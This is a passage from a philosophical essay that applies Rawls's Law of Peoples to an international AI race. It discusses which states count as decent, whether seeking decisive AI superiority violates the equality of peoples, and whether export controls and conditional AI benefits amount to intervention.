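Kok-Chor Tan considers Rawls's categories ideal types that no real country fits exactly. He gives the constitutions of Tunisia, Jordan, Singapore, Malaysia, Kuwait and possibly Saudi Arabia as close examples of decent societies. A government may not follow its constitution, though, and such a list can go out of date quickly. Tunisia, for example, became a democracy after a revolution in 2011, and then its president suspended parliament in 2021.

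Five countries involved in AI show how difficult classification can be. China is the main rival of the United States, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are investing heavily in data centers, Singapore is a regional technology hub, and Vietnam assembles chips. Their political institutions are easy to describe, but their treatment of individuals is harder to know because all five governments restrict the people who would report on it.

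Singapore is probably the closest to decent. It holds regular elections, though the same party has governed since 1959. Its limits on speech and assembly do not violate the rights on Rawls's list. Caning and detention without trial are more troubling, since the Universal Declaration prohibits degrading punishment and arbitrary detention. Singaporeans vote as individuals, not as members of groups, so if Singapore is decent, it is a kind of decent people that Rawls chose not to describe (p. 63).

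Vietnam has no expansionist designs on its neighbors, so it meets the first criterion fairly easily. Its Communist Party permits no rivals. The Fatherland Front, an umbrella body for organizations of women, farmers, workers and others, somewhat resembles a consultation hierarchy on paper, but the Party controls it. Vietnamese courts have also imprisoned bloggers and activists for criticizing the government, whereas Rawls requires officials to answer dissent. Vietnam is at best a benevolent absolutism, and it is debatable whether it honors enough human rights even for that.

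Saudi Arabia has a consultative council, but the king appoints its members. Rawls wanted elected bodies to represent the groups in a decent society (p. 88), and he knew that Islamic rulers had often used consultation to secure loyalty or to measure the strength of the opposition (p. 72). In 2018 the Saudi government allowed women to drive and arrested several of the women who had campaigned for it. In Rawls's imagined Kazanistan, by contrast, the rulers reformed because they listened to dissent. Saudi Arabia has also long banned public worship by non-Muslims, while a decent society must let people practice any religion in peace (p. 74). Saudi Arabia therefore seems less likely to qualify as decent than Kok-Chor Tan's "possibly" suggests.

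The United Arab Emirates does better on religion, since it permits churches and temples. Hereditary rulers govern it, and its national council only advises them. Most of its residents are foreigners, many of them migrant workers, and Rawls said little about people who live in a country for years without belonging to its people. If employers can force these workers to stay in their jobs, the country allows something close to the forced labor that Rawls's list of human rights rules out. Sudan's government accuses the Emirates of arming a paramilitary force in the Sudanese civil war, which the Emirates deny.

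China is the hardest case and the most important for the AI race. It has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but it presses territorial claims against its neighbors in the South China Sea and refuses to rule out taking Taiwan by force. Beijing considers Taiwan an internal matter. However, Rawls's definition of a liberal people does not require diplomatic recognition, and Taiwan has a democratic government and citizens who wish to live under it. An invasion of Taiwan would be aggression against another people on that definition.

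*Japan's China engagement conundrum*, a 2020 opinion piece in The Japan Times, claimed that Russia and China "now alarmingly resemble" Rawls's outlaw state. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has made the comparison much stronger for Russia. The evidence of aggression by China is still mixed.

The evidence on human rights is more damaging. Human-rights organizations and several governments accuse China of detaining a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang from 2017 onward. The Chinese government says it was running vocational training centers to prevent terrorism. If the accusations are true and the policy continues, China fits Rawls's footnote closely and would be an outlaw state even if it never attacked anyone.

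That would end China's claim to toleration, but it would not prove that China is a military threat. Rawls allowed war in self-defense only when a people sincerely and reasonably believes that an outlaw state's expansionist policies seriously endanger its security (pp. 90–91). Repression in Xinjiang is a reason to fear how China would treat people who came under its power, but it is weak evidence that China intends to expand that power. A liberal state that wants to race in self-defense needs separate evidence of expansionist intent.

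None of the five countries is clearly decent, and by a strict standard there might be no decent peoples anywhere, so Rawls's protection for them would protect nobody. But Rawls conceded that no country is liberal by such a standard either. If the United States counts as liberal despite its faults, it would be unfair to let comparable faults disqualify another country from counting as decent. And even countries that are plainly not decent keep their right of self-defense if they are peaceful and honor human rights.

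### Who decides?

In an AI race, a government will often have something to gain from how it classifies other countries. If L calls its rival an outlaw state, it can more easily defend a military buildup. If a rich monarchy buys L's chips and hosts its data centers, L has a reason to call the monarchy decent without examining its prisons. L may sincerely believe both judgments even though they serve its interests.

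In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, European states used a "standard of civilization" to decide which countries could join the international legal community. Kok-Chor Tan discusses the charge that Rawls repeats this practice, and he quotes the legal scholar Martti Koskenniemi, who fears that Rawls's theory turns people who merely think differently into enemies of humanity. Tan answers that non-liberal peoples can accept Rawls's standard for reasons of their own. As evidence, he notes that no state now openly rejects human rights, and that governments accused of violating them deny doing so.

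This defends the standard well but doesn't settle who should apply it. Two governments can agree that persecuting a minority makes a state an outlaw and still disagree about whether a particular state is doing so. In *The Dilemma of Realistic Utopia*, Yusheng Tan (2024) objects that decent peoples are only superficially equal in Rawls's theory, because liberal peoples choose the principles and decent peoples can only accept or reject them. This objection would be much stronger if liberal peoples also applied the principles alone.

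Some of Rawls's proposals would help when a state has to classify a country it is also racing, though he did not discuss that case. He wanted well-ordered peoples to set up a common forum, either inside the United Nations or in separate alliances, where they could form a shared opinion about regimes that are not well-ordered (p. 93). He expected officials to explain their foreign policy to other peoples (p. 56), and he warned of error, miscalculation and arrogance among those who propose sanctions (p. 83). L could therefore present its evidence against O to Kazanistan and other decent peoples. They have their own reasons to fear O if it is dangerous, and they have less to gain than L from an American-style buildup, so their agreement would give L's judgment some support.

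Before a forum of well-ordered peoples can meet, someone must decide who is well-ordered. The United Nations avoids this problem by including almost every country, but that gives outlaw states a vote too. L could more simply check its classifications by judging its partners by the same standard as its rivals. If jailing critics counts against China, it also counts against Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. If L upgrades its classification of a country soon after signing a chip deal with it, while the same people remain in prison, the deal probably explains the upgrade.

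A government under attack may have to judge its enemy immediately and on its own. A race for AI superiority takes years, so L has time to consult others and little excuse not to.

L's own status is also open to question. Rawls wrote that a liberal society that goes to war for wealth, natural resources, power or empire becomes an outlaw state itself (p. 91). The Japan Times opinion piece that compared China to an outlaw state also described the United States as drifting into political crisis under an illiberal presidency. Kazanistan has to decide whether L is still a liberal people or has become a dangerous state, at the same time as L is deciding whether Kazanistan is decent.

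## Does an overwhelming lead in itself violate the equality of peoples?

Suppose L is still a liberal people, Kazanistan is decent, and each recognizes the other as an equal. L then achieves decisive AI superiority but never uses it against Kazanistan. It makes no threats, breaks no treaties and stays out of Kazanistan's politics. If L has wronged Kazanistan at all, the wrong is having this power or having sought it.

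Rawls did not discuss the case of a liberal state with an overwhelming lead in AI. Some of his premises imply that such a state has done wrong, but other passages in *The Law of Peoples* suggest that peoples can be equal and still differ greatly in strength.

### The argument that it does

The argument has four steps. The first two come from Rawls, and the last two apply his theory to a case he did not consider.

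1. Peoples owe one another recognition as equals (p. 35).
2. The rules between peoples must be rules that their representatives could accept without knowing how strong their own people is (p. 32).
3. Representatives in that position would reject a rule that lets any people acquire, if it can, the power to coerce all the others.
4. A state that seeks decisive superiority acts on that rule.

If all four steps hold, a state that seeks decisive superiority is not treating other peoples as equals.

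The third step has to fit Rawls's procedure, in which the representatives debate only what the eight principles mean. Among other things, they would have to decide whether respecting another people's independence requires only leaving that people alone, or also not gaining the power to end its independence at will. According to the third step, the representatives would choose the stricter interpretation.

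L could answer that the permission to race treats peoples equally because they all have it. But only one people can win, and the strong start ahead. A law that allowed any citizen to make himself king would also give all citizens the same permission, but their equality would end as soon as one succeeded.

L could also reject the fourth step by describing its rule as "a people may build the defenses it needs", which everyone could accept. That description is honest only if L needs decisive superiority to be safe, because self-defense does not explain why L would want more than it needs to deter O. If L does need decisive superiority, its argument depends on how dangerous O is, and L has conceded that a state without such an enemy would have no excuse for seeking it.

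### Ten peoples choose between parity and a race

An invented example shows what the third step assumes. The representatives of ten peoples must choose between parity in AI and a free race from behind the veil of ignorance. Each people has a strength score covering weapons, technology and anything else that helps it resist pressure. Under parity, the peoples keep pace with one another in AI and each scores 60. In a free race, the winner scores 400 and the other nine score 40 each.

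| | Parity | Free race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest people | 60 | 400 |
| Each of the other nine | 60 | 40 |
| The other nine combined | 540 | 360 |
| Average of all ten | 60 | 76 |

The race has the higher average, since (400 + 9 × 40) ÷ 10 = 76. If allies can add their scores together, the winner also has decisive superiority, because the nine losers combined have only 360.

Rawls's peoples reject utilitarianism (p. 40), so a higher average is not enough for them. Compared with parity, the winner gains 340 points and the nine losers lose 180 in total, but the winner cannot justify the race to a loser by pointing out that its own gain is larger than the losers' combined loss.

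This does not yet lead the representatives to choose parity, because one of them might prefer the race for her own people's sake. She does not know which people she represents, so she might estimate her chance of winning at one in ten. Her expected score is then 0.1 × 400 + 0.9 × 40, which is 76 again. Because she is making a bet and asks nobody to suffer for anyone else's benefit, the rejection of utilitarianism on p. 40 does not by itself rule out her choice.

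In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued against such bets, though his argument was about citizens. He thought the parties should choose the option whose worst outcome is best, which here is parity. He said this much caution makes sense only when the parties have no probabilities they can trust, care little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The first condition is doubtful in the example, because with ten peoples and one winner, one in ten is a natural guess for each people's chance of winning. So the argument for parity has to rest mainly on the other two conditions.

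Suppose a people needs 50 points to keep its independence. Under parity all ten peoples are independent, and after the race only one is. A representative who bets on the race gives up certain independence for a one-in-ten chance of having it with 350 points to spare. Rawls's liberal peoples do not want more territory or power over other populations (p. 47), so the extra points are worth little to them, though they might tempt a state that wanted to rule others. Their representatives would choose parity even if they were not especially afraid of risk.

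If a people needs only 30 points to stay independent, all ten keep their independence either way, and the representatives have no strong reason to prevent the race. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that 40 points are too few to resist a people with 400. That is plausible for strength, because a society's ability to resist an attack depends on how strong the attacker is. A similar assumption about wealth would not be plausible, since a society with a modest income can run just institutions next door to a very rich one.

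The example also assumes that parity is possible and that the peoples can check whether everyone is keeping to it. Rawls's ideal theory allows these assumptions because everyone in it complies. If one of the ten is an outlaw state that cheats, the agreement may only guarantee that this state gains the overwhelming lead.

Losing is also harder to accept because the race happens only once. If the ten peoples raced again every 20 years with equal chances, each would average 76 points over a long enough period. But a winner with 400 points could prevent the next race.

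### Equal in rights or equal in power?

On a different reading of Rawls, the example is irrelevant because the equality of peoples is equality of rights and standing, not strength. Luxembourg is much weaker than the United States, yet both may refuse a treaty, both have a claim to be left alone, and neither is bound by rules it had no part in making. L has not taken away Kazanistan's equal rights or standing.

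Rawls started from the equality and equal rights of all peoples (p. 41) and allowed "functional" inequalities, which serve a purpose in a shared institution. Larger peoples contribute more to a cooperative bank and pay larger dues to a Confederation of Peoples, his idealized United Nations (p. 43), and they receive proportionately more in return (p. 41). He compared this to citizens of a liberal society accepting some differences in income and position (p. 35).

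These passages show that equal peoples need not be equal in everything, but they do little to defend a race for AI superiority. The peoples agree to functional inequalities to serve ends they share, and only once their baseline equality is secure, whereas nobody asked Kazanistan to agree to L's advantage.

A sentence on p. 39 looks more helpful to L, but it is too brief and ambiguous to decide the question for either side. Rawls wrote that inequalities of power and wealth are to be "decided by all peoples for themselves". This could mean that each people decides how strong to become, in which case L may race, or that all peoples decide together, in which case L may not race without the others' consent. The sentence comes at the end of a discussion of borders and leads into the duty to assist burdened societies, so Rawls was probably not thinking about an arms race.

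L's best evidence may be that Rawls did not condemn American military dominance, though the United States had by far the strongest armed forces in the world when his book appeared in 1999. He did condemn some of what the United States had done with its power, including the overthrow of governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. He blamed monopolistic and oligarchic interests that used national security as a pretext and kept the public uninformed (p. 53). His remedy was for democracies to live up to their ideals at home, and he did not suggest that a strong democracy should be weaker, so he seems to have objected to the misuse of American power rather than its size.

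That is a reasonable inference, but it does not extend to decisive superiority. Rawls said he would mostly leave aside nuclear weapons and other urgent problems of foreign policy (p. 8), so his silence on a military question is weak evidence. American superiority in 1999 also had limits, since Russia and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. And the covert operations he listed would worry a representative who might turn out to speak for a weak country, because they show that even a democracy may use its power against weaker countries, including other democracies.

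Rawls agreed with the criticism that constitutional liberties alone are "purely formal" (p. 49), and he warned that when wealth within a society is too unequal, the rich tend to dominate the rest and increasingly control politics (p. 50). If formal equality is not enough for citizens, why should it be enough for peoples?

Rawls pointed out that persons live under many governments and that each people wants to preserve its own society's equality and independence (p. 41). This can justify tolerating large differences in wealth, because each government can look after its own citizens even if foreigners are richer, but it cannot justify decisive superiority, which lets a foreign power overrule the government those citizens rely on.

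Formal equality may mean little in practice, as the right of self-defense shows. In a footnote, Rawls allowed a liberal people to go to war when another state presses it to accept terms so oppressive that no self-respecting people could agree to them. His example was a demand he presumed Germany had made of France before the First World War (p. 48). After L's victory, Kazanistan still has its own right of self-defense, but using it against L would be hopeless.

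The formal reading therefore fits most of what Rawls wrote about equality. But it does not show that his representatives, who do not know whether they speak for L or for Kazanistan, would be satisfied with a right they might never be able to use.

### Power that nobody uses

Republicanism, a theory of freedom, offers a more direct reason to object to L's power. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him spend his days as he likes. Republican theorists say the slave is unfree because everything he does depends on the master's continuing goodwill, whereas on one common view he is free to the extent that nobody interferes with him. Republicans call this dependence domination, and they define freedom as its absence.

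Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of this view today. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) applies it to world politics. He hopes for a world in which states do not dominate their own members, and no other state, international agency or multinational corporation dominates a people. Including corporations is important for AI because a company may hold the most powerful systems before any government does. In *What is a Free State?*, Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni argue that globalization has released unchecked forms of power that give both states and non-state actors new opportunities to dominate states.

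Lanoszka (2013), in *Beyond consent and coercion*, uses the same idea to classify unequal relations between states. Lanoszka asks whether the weaker state's choices depend on what the stronger one happens to want, whereas scholars often ask how far the weaker state has consented to the stronger one's leadership and how far it has been coerced. Under domination, the stronger state can assert its supremacy whenever it pleases.

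By this test, L dominates Kazanistan. Kazanistan sets its own taxes, practices its own religion and chooses its own trading partners, but only because L does not mind. Its diplomats may start to guess what L would mind and avoid it, perhaps without L noticing.

The victim is less clear. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) is willing to assume that dominating a collective agent matters only because of how it affects the individuals within it. If so, L could point out that Kazanistan's rulers already have power over its people and keep some of them out of the highest offices. But L's power adds a second authority above those rulers, and the people have even less control over it.

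Republicans also disagree about which states have a valid claim against domination by outsiders. On Pettit's view, only states that represent their people do. Kazanistan consults its people but does not let them choose their government, so it might not qualify. The article *The Domination of States* challenges this restriction, arguing that dominating any state also dominates its people, because it affects at least their power to decide what kind of constitution to have. This version fits Kazanistan much better. If Kazanistan's reformers one day want a democracy, whether they can have one should not depend on L's approval.

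The republican view can easily count too much as domination. Under parity, each of the ten peoples has 60 points and the other nine together have 540, enough to crush it if they all agreed to. If the mere ability to interfere counts as domination, Canada is unfree because it borders the United States, and every people is dominated even under parity, so the representatives have no reason to prefer parity.

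For republicans, the amount of power a state has should matter less than how easily it could use that power at will. A coalition of nine forms only if all nine governments agree, while the winner of the AI race needs no one else's agreement. Costs, laws, allies and voters can also restrain a strong state, and all of them give Canada some protection.

Such a restraint can weaken even if the winner becomes no stronger. If the winner has 300 points instead of 400, the nine losers can resist together because they have 360. If one of them drops out, the other eight can still resist with 320. But if the winner bribes or frightens two of them into staying neutral, the remaining seven have 280 and can no longer resist, so the winner has gained decisive superiority over them.

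### How much of this could Rawls accept?

Rawls traced peoples' insistence on equal recognition to what he called proper self-respect, based on their history and cultural achievements (pp. 34–35). The republican objection seems easy to bring into his theory on this basis, since if L makes Kazanistan helpless, it has surely failed to show respect.

But Rawls also wrote that a liberal people's self-respect rests on its citizens' freedom and its own institutions, and does not depend on being superior or inferior to others (pp. 47–48). If Kazanistan's self-respect is similar, the country can be weak without feeling humiliated, so weakness alone is not an insult. The same passage counts against L, because a people whose self-respect does not depend on superiority has no reason to seek it out of pride.

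L shows contempt for its equals if it planned to put every other country at its mercy, but not necessarily if it got its power because its scientists did better than anyone expected. For republicans, Kazanistan is equally unfree in both cases. Rawls's idea of self-respect can therefore explain what is wrong with seeking decisive superiority, but not what is wrong with having it.

The criterion of reciprocity goes a little further, since it rules out terms that others accept only because they are dominated. But it restricts L's proposals rather than its strength, so L can satisfy it while holding an overwhelming lead if it proposes only terms it sincerely believes an equal would accept.

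A better argument appeals to assurance. Rawls's peoples come to trust one another by seeing one another keep the rules. Even if Kazanistan watches L behave well for 20 years, it will learn only how L behaves under the governments it has had so far, not what a worse government would do. If L were less powerful, Kazanistan would not have to rely on that trust alone, because L would suffer consequences for breaking the rules.

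This gives representatives behind the veil a reason to object to L's power even if they reject the republican theory of freedom. They want their people's independence to be secure, and under L's supremacy it would depend on the good intentions of every future government of L. They can object without believing that every weak country is unfree, a view Rawls could not accept, since he readily treated large and small peoples as equals.

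So Rawls can accept the republican conclusion about decisive superiority while rejecting the general theory behind it, and he would not have to condemn a power that others can still check.

### Rules for the world economy

Kazanistan could also come to depend on L without any threat of force. It might run its hospitals, banks and government offices on L's AI because no other supplier offers anything nearly as good. Rawls's eight principles have little bearing on this kind of dependence, and one of his critics thinks this omission is a fundamental mistake.

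Buchanan (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, finds it plausible to have representatives of peoples choose the principles for relations between states. But he argues that they would choose quite different principles from Rawls's if they took account of the "global basic structure". A society's basic structure is its main institutions, which shape people's lives before they make any choices of their own. The global equivalent would include the systems of trade, finance and property that help determine how well each country does. Buchanan thinks representatives who knew about this structure would want principles of distributive justice for it. He concludes that the Law of Peoples suits a "vanished Westphalian world" of separate and largely self-sufficient states.

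AI makes his point more pressing, since a few companies in a few countries supply the most advanced chips and models. A representative might turn out to speak for a country that sells them or one that can only buy them. She would want to know who sets the terms of sale and the technical standards, and whether a country that becomes dependent on one supplier can ever stop relying on it.

Rawls was closer to this than the criticism suggests. He described the Law of Peoples as governing "the basic structure of the relations between peoples" (p. 33). In a footnote on trade, he warned that without fair background conditions, market transactions will not stay fair and unjustified inequalities will gradually develop among peoples (p. 42). He assumed that rich nations would not try to monopolize markets or form cartels, and he wanted corrections if cooperative organizations had unjustified distributive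 effects between peoples (p. 43). A race to control the world's supply of AI would violate the assumption about monopolies even if L never built a weapon.

Buchanan still has a point, because Rawls offered few rules for keeping background conditions fair. Rawls's main remedy for inequality is the duty to assist burdened societies, and Kazanistan is not burdened. It may need no aid and still be unable to manage without L's technology.

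Edmundson and Schrepfer (2019), in *Neoliberalism Versus Distributional Autonomy*, point out that Rawls left out a liberal state's need for "distributional autonomy", meaning control over how income and wealth are distributed among its own citizens. They propose a charter between liberal states that would guarantee each a minimum of it. They were not writing about AI, but their point applies if AI takes over much of the work in a country and foreign companies collect most of the profits. Rawls expected a liberal people to give all its citizens the means to use their freedoms and to act as employer of last resort (p. 50). A government that cannot tax those profits may be unable to do either, even if it is safe from invasion.

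Buchanan also objects that the populations of real states are not "peoples" in Rawls's sense, and that the Law of Peoples has no principles for conflicts between groups within a state. Equality between governments may therefore protect rulers but not the groups they govern. If L treats Kazanistan's rulers as equals and sells them AI, they could use it against a minority that L never consulted, even if the terms were fair to Kazanistan as a whole.

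### Judging the three levels

An AI lead does not violate the equality of peoples. Some country will always be ahead in any technology, and preventing that would require holding back whoever invents something first. Representatives who do not know whether their people will be the inventor would gain little from such a rule and lose the benefits of the inventions. They would want rules against monopoly and some protection for countries that come to depend on a foreign supplier. A government can therefore seek "dominance", the term used in American policy, without wronging anyone if that dominance consists only of better products and a large share of a fair market.

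AI-based military superiority is harder to judge. Rawls's acceptance of American power suggests that such superiority is compatible with equality, and by definition other countries can still deter an attack. But Kazanistan could not deter L by itself. Its independence is fairly secure despite L's superiority if other countries would come to its defense. If none would, Kazanistan is already in the same position as the losers of the race would be, and L owes it more than a promise of good behavior.

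Seeking decisive superiority violates the equality of peoples when no serious threat requires it. This follows from Rawls's veil of ignorance together with his claim that peoples want secure independence and do not wish to rule others, though he did not draw the conclusion himself. Someone who thinks peoples would gladly risk their independence for a chance at supremacy, or that those left behind would be safe anyway, can reject this conclusion.

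A state that reaches decisive superiority by accident has not shown the same disrespect as one that sought it. But it can see that other peoples' independence now depends on its will, and if it refuses every workable check, such as some form of joint control, it is choosing to keep them in that position. Similarly, a government may seek only a modest lead, which then grows far larger as its AI systems design their successors. If the government understands what is happening and carries on when it could safely stop, it is now seeking decisive superiority.

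## Which methods of racing count as intervention?

A liberal state can wrong other peoples in how it pursues AI superiority, even if it never gets far ahead. It might cut off their supply of chips, offer medicines in exchange for their support, or tamper with their politics. Rawls's fourth principle, the duty of non-intervention, is the standard for judging these methods.

### What the duty covers

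Rawls stated the duty of non-intervention in one line (p. 37). His exceptions all concern countries that have done something gravely wrong, so none covers a decent people that is merely an obstacle to another state's goals. For example, a people may not claim self-determination in order to subjugate another people, and the American South had no right to secede in 1860–61 because it did so to preserve slavery (p. 38). Well-ordered peoples may also pressure outlaw states by denying them economic help or excluding them from cooperative arrangements (p. 93).

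Rawls never defined "intervention". He meant more than invasion, since for him toleration also rules out economic and diplomatic sanctions against decent peoples. A workable definition based on his remarks is that a liberal state intervenes in Kazanistan, his imagined decent people, when it uses pressure or deception to settle a question that is Kazanistan's to decide.

By this definition, building up its own AI does not count as intervention by L. New data centers and better models in L may change the world Kazanistan lives in, but Kazanistan still makes its own decisions. If L ends up with decisive superiority, the objection is to its power, not to any intervention. Hiring Kazanistan's best engineers is not intervention either, because a decent people has to let its members emigrate. Buying up most of the world's chips to keep them from others would be an unfair trade practice, but not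 intervention.

The harder cases are methods that L aims at other countries.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended license requirements worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and formally withdrew it later, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with narrower controls.

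The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, it drops the earlier control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. So American controls now apply mainly to chips and related technology.

The rule is a response to Chinese companies that got around the old controls by renting computing power in other countries, including some in Southeast Asia. Exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly equal to 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

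Exporters also need a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. A similar requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, except for deals among preapproved companies. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the official reason for listing the first five countries is a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted elsewhere.

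These controls mainly target China, and their purpose is security. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the government's concerns as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance. If the target is an outlaw state like O, Rawls's theory clearly permits the controls, since it allows well-ordered peoples to deny such states much more than chips.

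To defend restrictions on countries that are not targets, L can argue that no people has a right to another's technology. Rawls's duty of assistance applies to burdened societies, and his rules for fair trade forbid monopolies and cartels but do not require anyone to sell. If L invents a chip and keeps it, Kazanistan still has everything it had before. A license requirement is also milder than a ban, because officials decide each application on its merits. The American list does not seem to be based on how countries govern themselves, since it groups Brazil and Indonesia, which elect their governments, with Singapore, where one party dominates.

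This is a good defense of refusing to sell, but the American rule also covers transfers within a foreign country, so a company in Singapore may need Washington's permission to pass its chips to another company in Singapore. The control on data centers also covers foreign products that contain the restricted American items. L may attach conditions to goods it sells, but its claim to control them gets weaker as they change hands and other countries build them into their own products.

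The rule also treats companies in the same country differently. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, recipients in the five countries need no license if they or their parent companies have headquarters in the United States and the parties meet reporting requirements. An American cloud company in São Paulo can therefore get chips more easily than its Brazilian competitor. The reason may be security, because American authorities can more easily punish a company based in the United States. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage, and Brazil cannot tell which reason mattered more.

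Brazil and Singapore bear these burdens because of what smugglers and Chinese customers might do, not because of anything they did wrong. That is unfair if L could achieve the same security while burdening them less, but it is not yet intervention.

Export controls come closer to intervention when L uses them to change how another country enforces its laws. When American officials decide on export licenses, they consider how well the destination country controls its own exports and how closely it works with them on enforcement. Asianet Newsable reports that the Commerce Department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures including import restrictions. If L restricted imports from Kazanistan until it policed its companies as L wished, that would be an economic sanction against a decent people. L might justify the sanction if Kazanistan had broken an agreement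 or was knowingly arming an aggressor, but not if Kazanistan had only declined to enforce a foreign law.

L could instead negotiate a policy with the countries whose ports and data centers matter most, using the kind of common forum that Rawls proposed, so that Kazanistan would be enforcing a rule it had helped to write.

We can check what the controls are for by seeing what L does if Kazanistan stops the smuggling but keeps its religious restrictions on high office. If L lifts the controls, they were about chips, but if it finds a new reason to keep them, it was probably using them as a sanction all along.

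### Benefits in exchange for supporting democracy

Rawls asked whether anyone should offer a decent people incentives to become more liberal, and gave what he called "a few orienting suggestions" (pp. 84–85). He thought an idealized United Nations should not offer such incentives, because doing so would cause serious conflict among its members. He also wrote that it is not reasonable for a liberal people to make such subsidies part of its foreign policy, though private citizens may raise money for the purpose. A decent people may also ask an international fund for help with reform, but the fund should treat the request like any other loan application.

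Rawls reasoned that self-determination is an important good for a people, so liberal foreign policy should not even appear coercive. He knew that real institutions do not follow this advice and noted that the International Monetary Fund often attaches political conditions to its loans.

Huw Williams defends a strict reading of this passage in *Beyond Democracy Promotion* (2021), arguing that Rawls rejected even "soft" ways of promoting democracy. Williams reports two arguments for rejecting them from the philosopher David Reidy. The first concerns respect for persons. The members of a decent society can reason about politics and have ways to press for reform, so outsiders who push them toward it treat them as less capable than they are. The second concerns respect for peoples, which lose their standing as equals when others try to manage their development. Reidy adds that today's liberal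 countries had their own struggles and revolutions, and should not assume that others are incapable of the same.

Rawls ruled out incentives from governments but allowed private ones, so Williams goes slightly too far in saying that Rawls ruled out any attempt to provide incentives. The exception for private incentives wouldn't cover the entente strategy, because governments would run it.

Amodei's 2024 essay describes the coalition's military superiority as the "stick" and its offer of AI benefits, in exchange for help in promoting democracy, as the "carrot". This offer differs somewhat from the subsidies Rawls discussed, which would pay a country to change its own constitution, because Kazanistan could support Amodei's coalition abroad without changing at home.

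Amodei's condition therefore seems milder, but in one way it demands more. Kazanistan would have to help turn other decent peoples into democracies, and so endorse the view that governments like its own ought to disappear. Rawls also worried about the appearance of coercion even when a liberal people offered only money, whereas Amodei's coalition would make its offer while holding overwhelming military power.

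An offer made by an AI company is still foreign policy if a coalition of governments decides who receives the AI and on what political terms. Rawls's allowance for private funding wouldn't cover such an offer, because he was thinking of citizens who raise money for a cause.

One objection to Rawls is that his advice would condemn arrangements that many people admire, such as the European Union. The Union admits only democracies, and the prospect of joining gave governments in Central and Eastern Europe a strong incentive to reform. But its members make laws together, so each has a direct interest in how the others choose their governments. Members of the coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would keep full authority over their own affairs, which makes it harder to justify asking them to support democracy as a condition of sharing medicines or chips.

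Incentives might also fail. Williams discusses Chris Lazarus, who found no reliable evidence that Western democracy promotion had led to lasting democracy in the countries it targeted, and thought it had provoked a backlash. But Lazarus wanted to reform the policy rather than abandon it, and few of the programs he criticized offered anything as valuable as advanced AI might be.

### Can Kazanistan refuse?

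The obvious defense of conditional benefits is that they are only an offer, so Kazanistan can refuse them and be as well off as it was before.

Suppose Kazanistan's standard of living is 100, and L offers AI that would raise it to 150. If Kazanistan refuses and stays at 100, it has missed a gain but lost nothing. Now suppose countries that accepted the offer begin to take Kazanistan's export customers. Buying second-best AI elsewhere would leave Kazanistan at 90, but L has blocked every other supplier, so refusal leaves it at 70. Competition accounts for 10 points of the loss and L's blockade for the other 20. L still calls this an offer, but it works as a threat to make Kazanistan 20 points worse off if it refuses.

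Export controls and conditional benefits can be coercive together even if neither would be alone. The entente strategy includes both, though Amodei aims the controls at adversaries. He also wants to make staying outside the coalition less and less attractive. The coalition could do this by making membership better, which leaves outsiders with what they had, or by making life outside worse, which puts pressure on countries that may have done nothing wrong.

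Even without a blockade, some benefits are too important to refuse. If L offered Kazanistan a cure for a disease that was killing thousands of its children, on the condition that it change its constitution, the government could hardly refuse. L would not be threatening anyone, since it did not cause the disease, but it would be using sick children as leverage over a political question. Rawls wanted the rules among peoples to include provisions, as far as possible, for meeting basic needs in every liberal and decent society (p. 38). L should therefore not attach any political conditions to that kind of help.

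A cosmopolitan might reply that Kazanistan's religious minorities could want L to attach the condition, because it would help them win equal rights. They may want this, but L would be guessing that they do. If they and their allies persuade their government to ask for help with reform, Rawls had no objection to an international fund lending it money on ordinary terms.

L may attach other conditions. It can require Kazanistan not to pass L's AI to O, since that concerns the use of the product and L's own safety. It can also insist that Kazanistan not use the AI to violate human rights, because Kazanistan has already accepted human rights as a principle among peoples. Rawls also thought that promoting human rights should be a fixed concern of every just or decent people's foreign policy (p. 48). The entente strategy would be much easier to reconcile with his theory if the coalition asked its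 partners to support peace and human rights instead of democracy. Williams recommends a similar change for Western foreign policy in general, with decency as the basic standard.

### Selling a complete AI system

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. A "full-stack" package includes chips and servers, data systems, AI models, security software, and cloud and networking services, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports that groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026. In November the department selected 33 groups, led by 19 different companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian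 American CEOs Selected*.

The selected groups compete for foreign customers with help from the US government, which may include diplomatic support, federal financing and faster decisions on export licenses. William Kimmitt, who heads the International Trade Administration, said the program would help ensure that global AI infrastructure is built on "American technology, standards, and values".

On its face, this is ordinary trade. The program is open to any willing buyer, and its purpose is to sell American products and keep Chinese competitors from taking the market. Many buyers can also choose between American and Chinese suppliers, which gives them some protection against both. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America.

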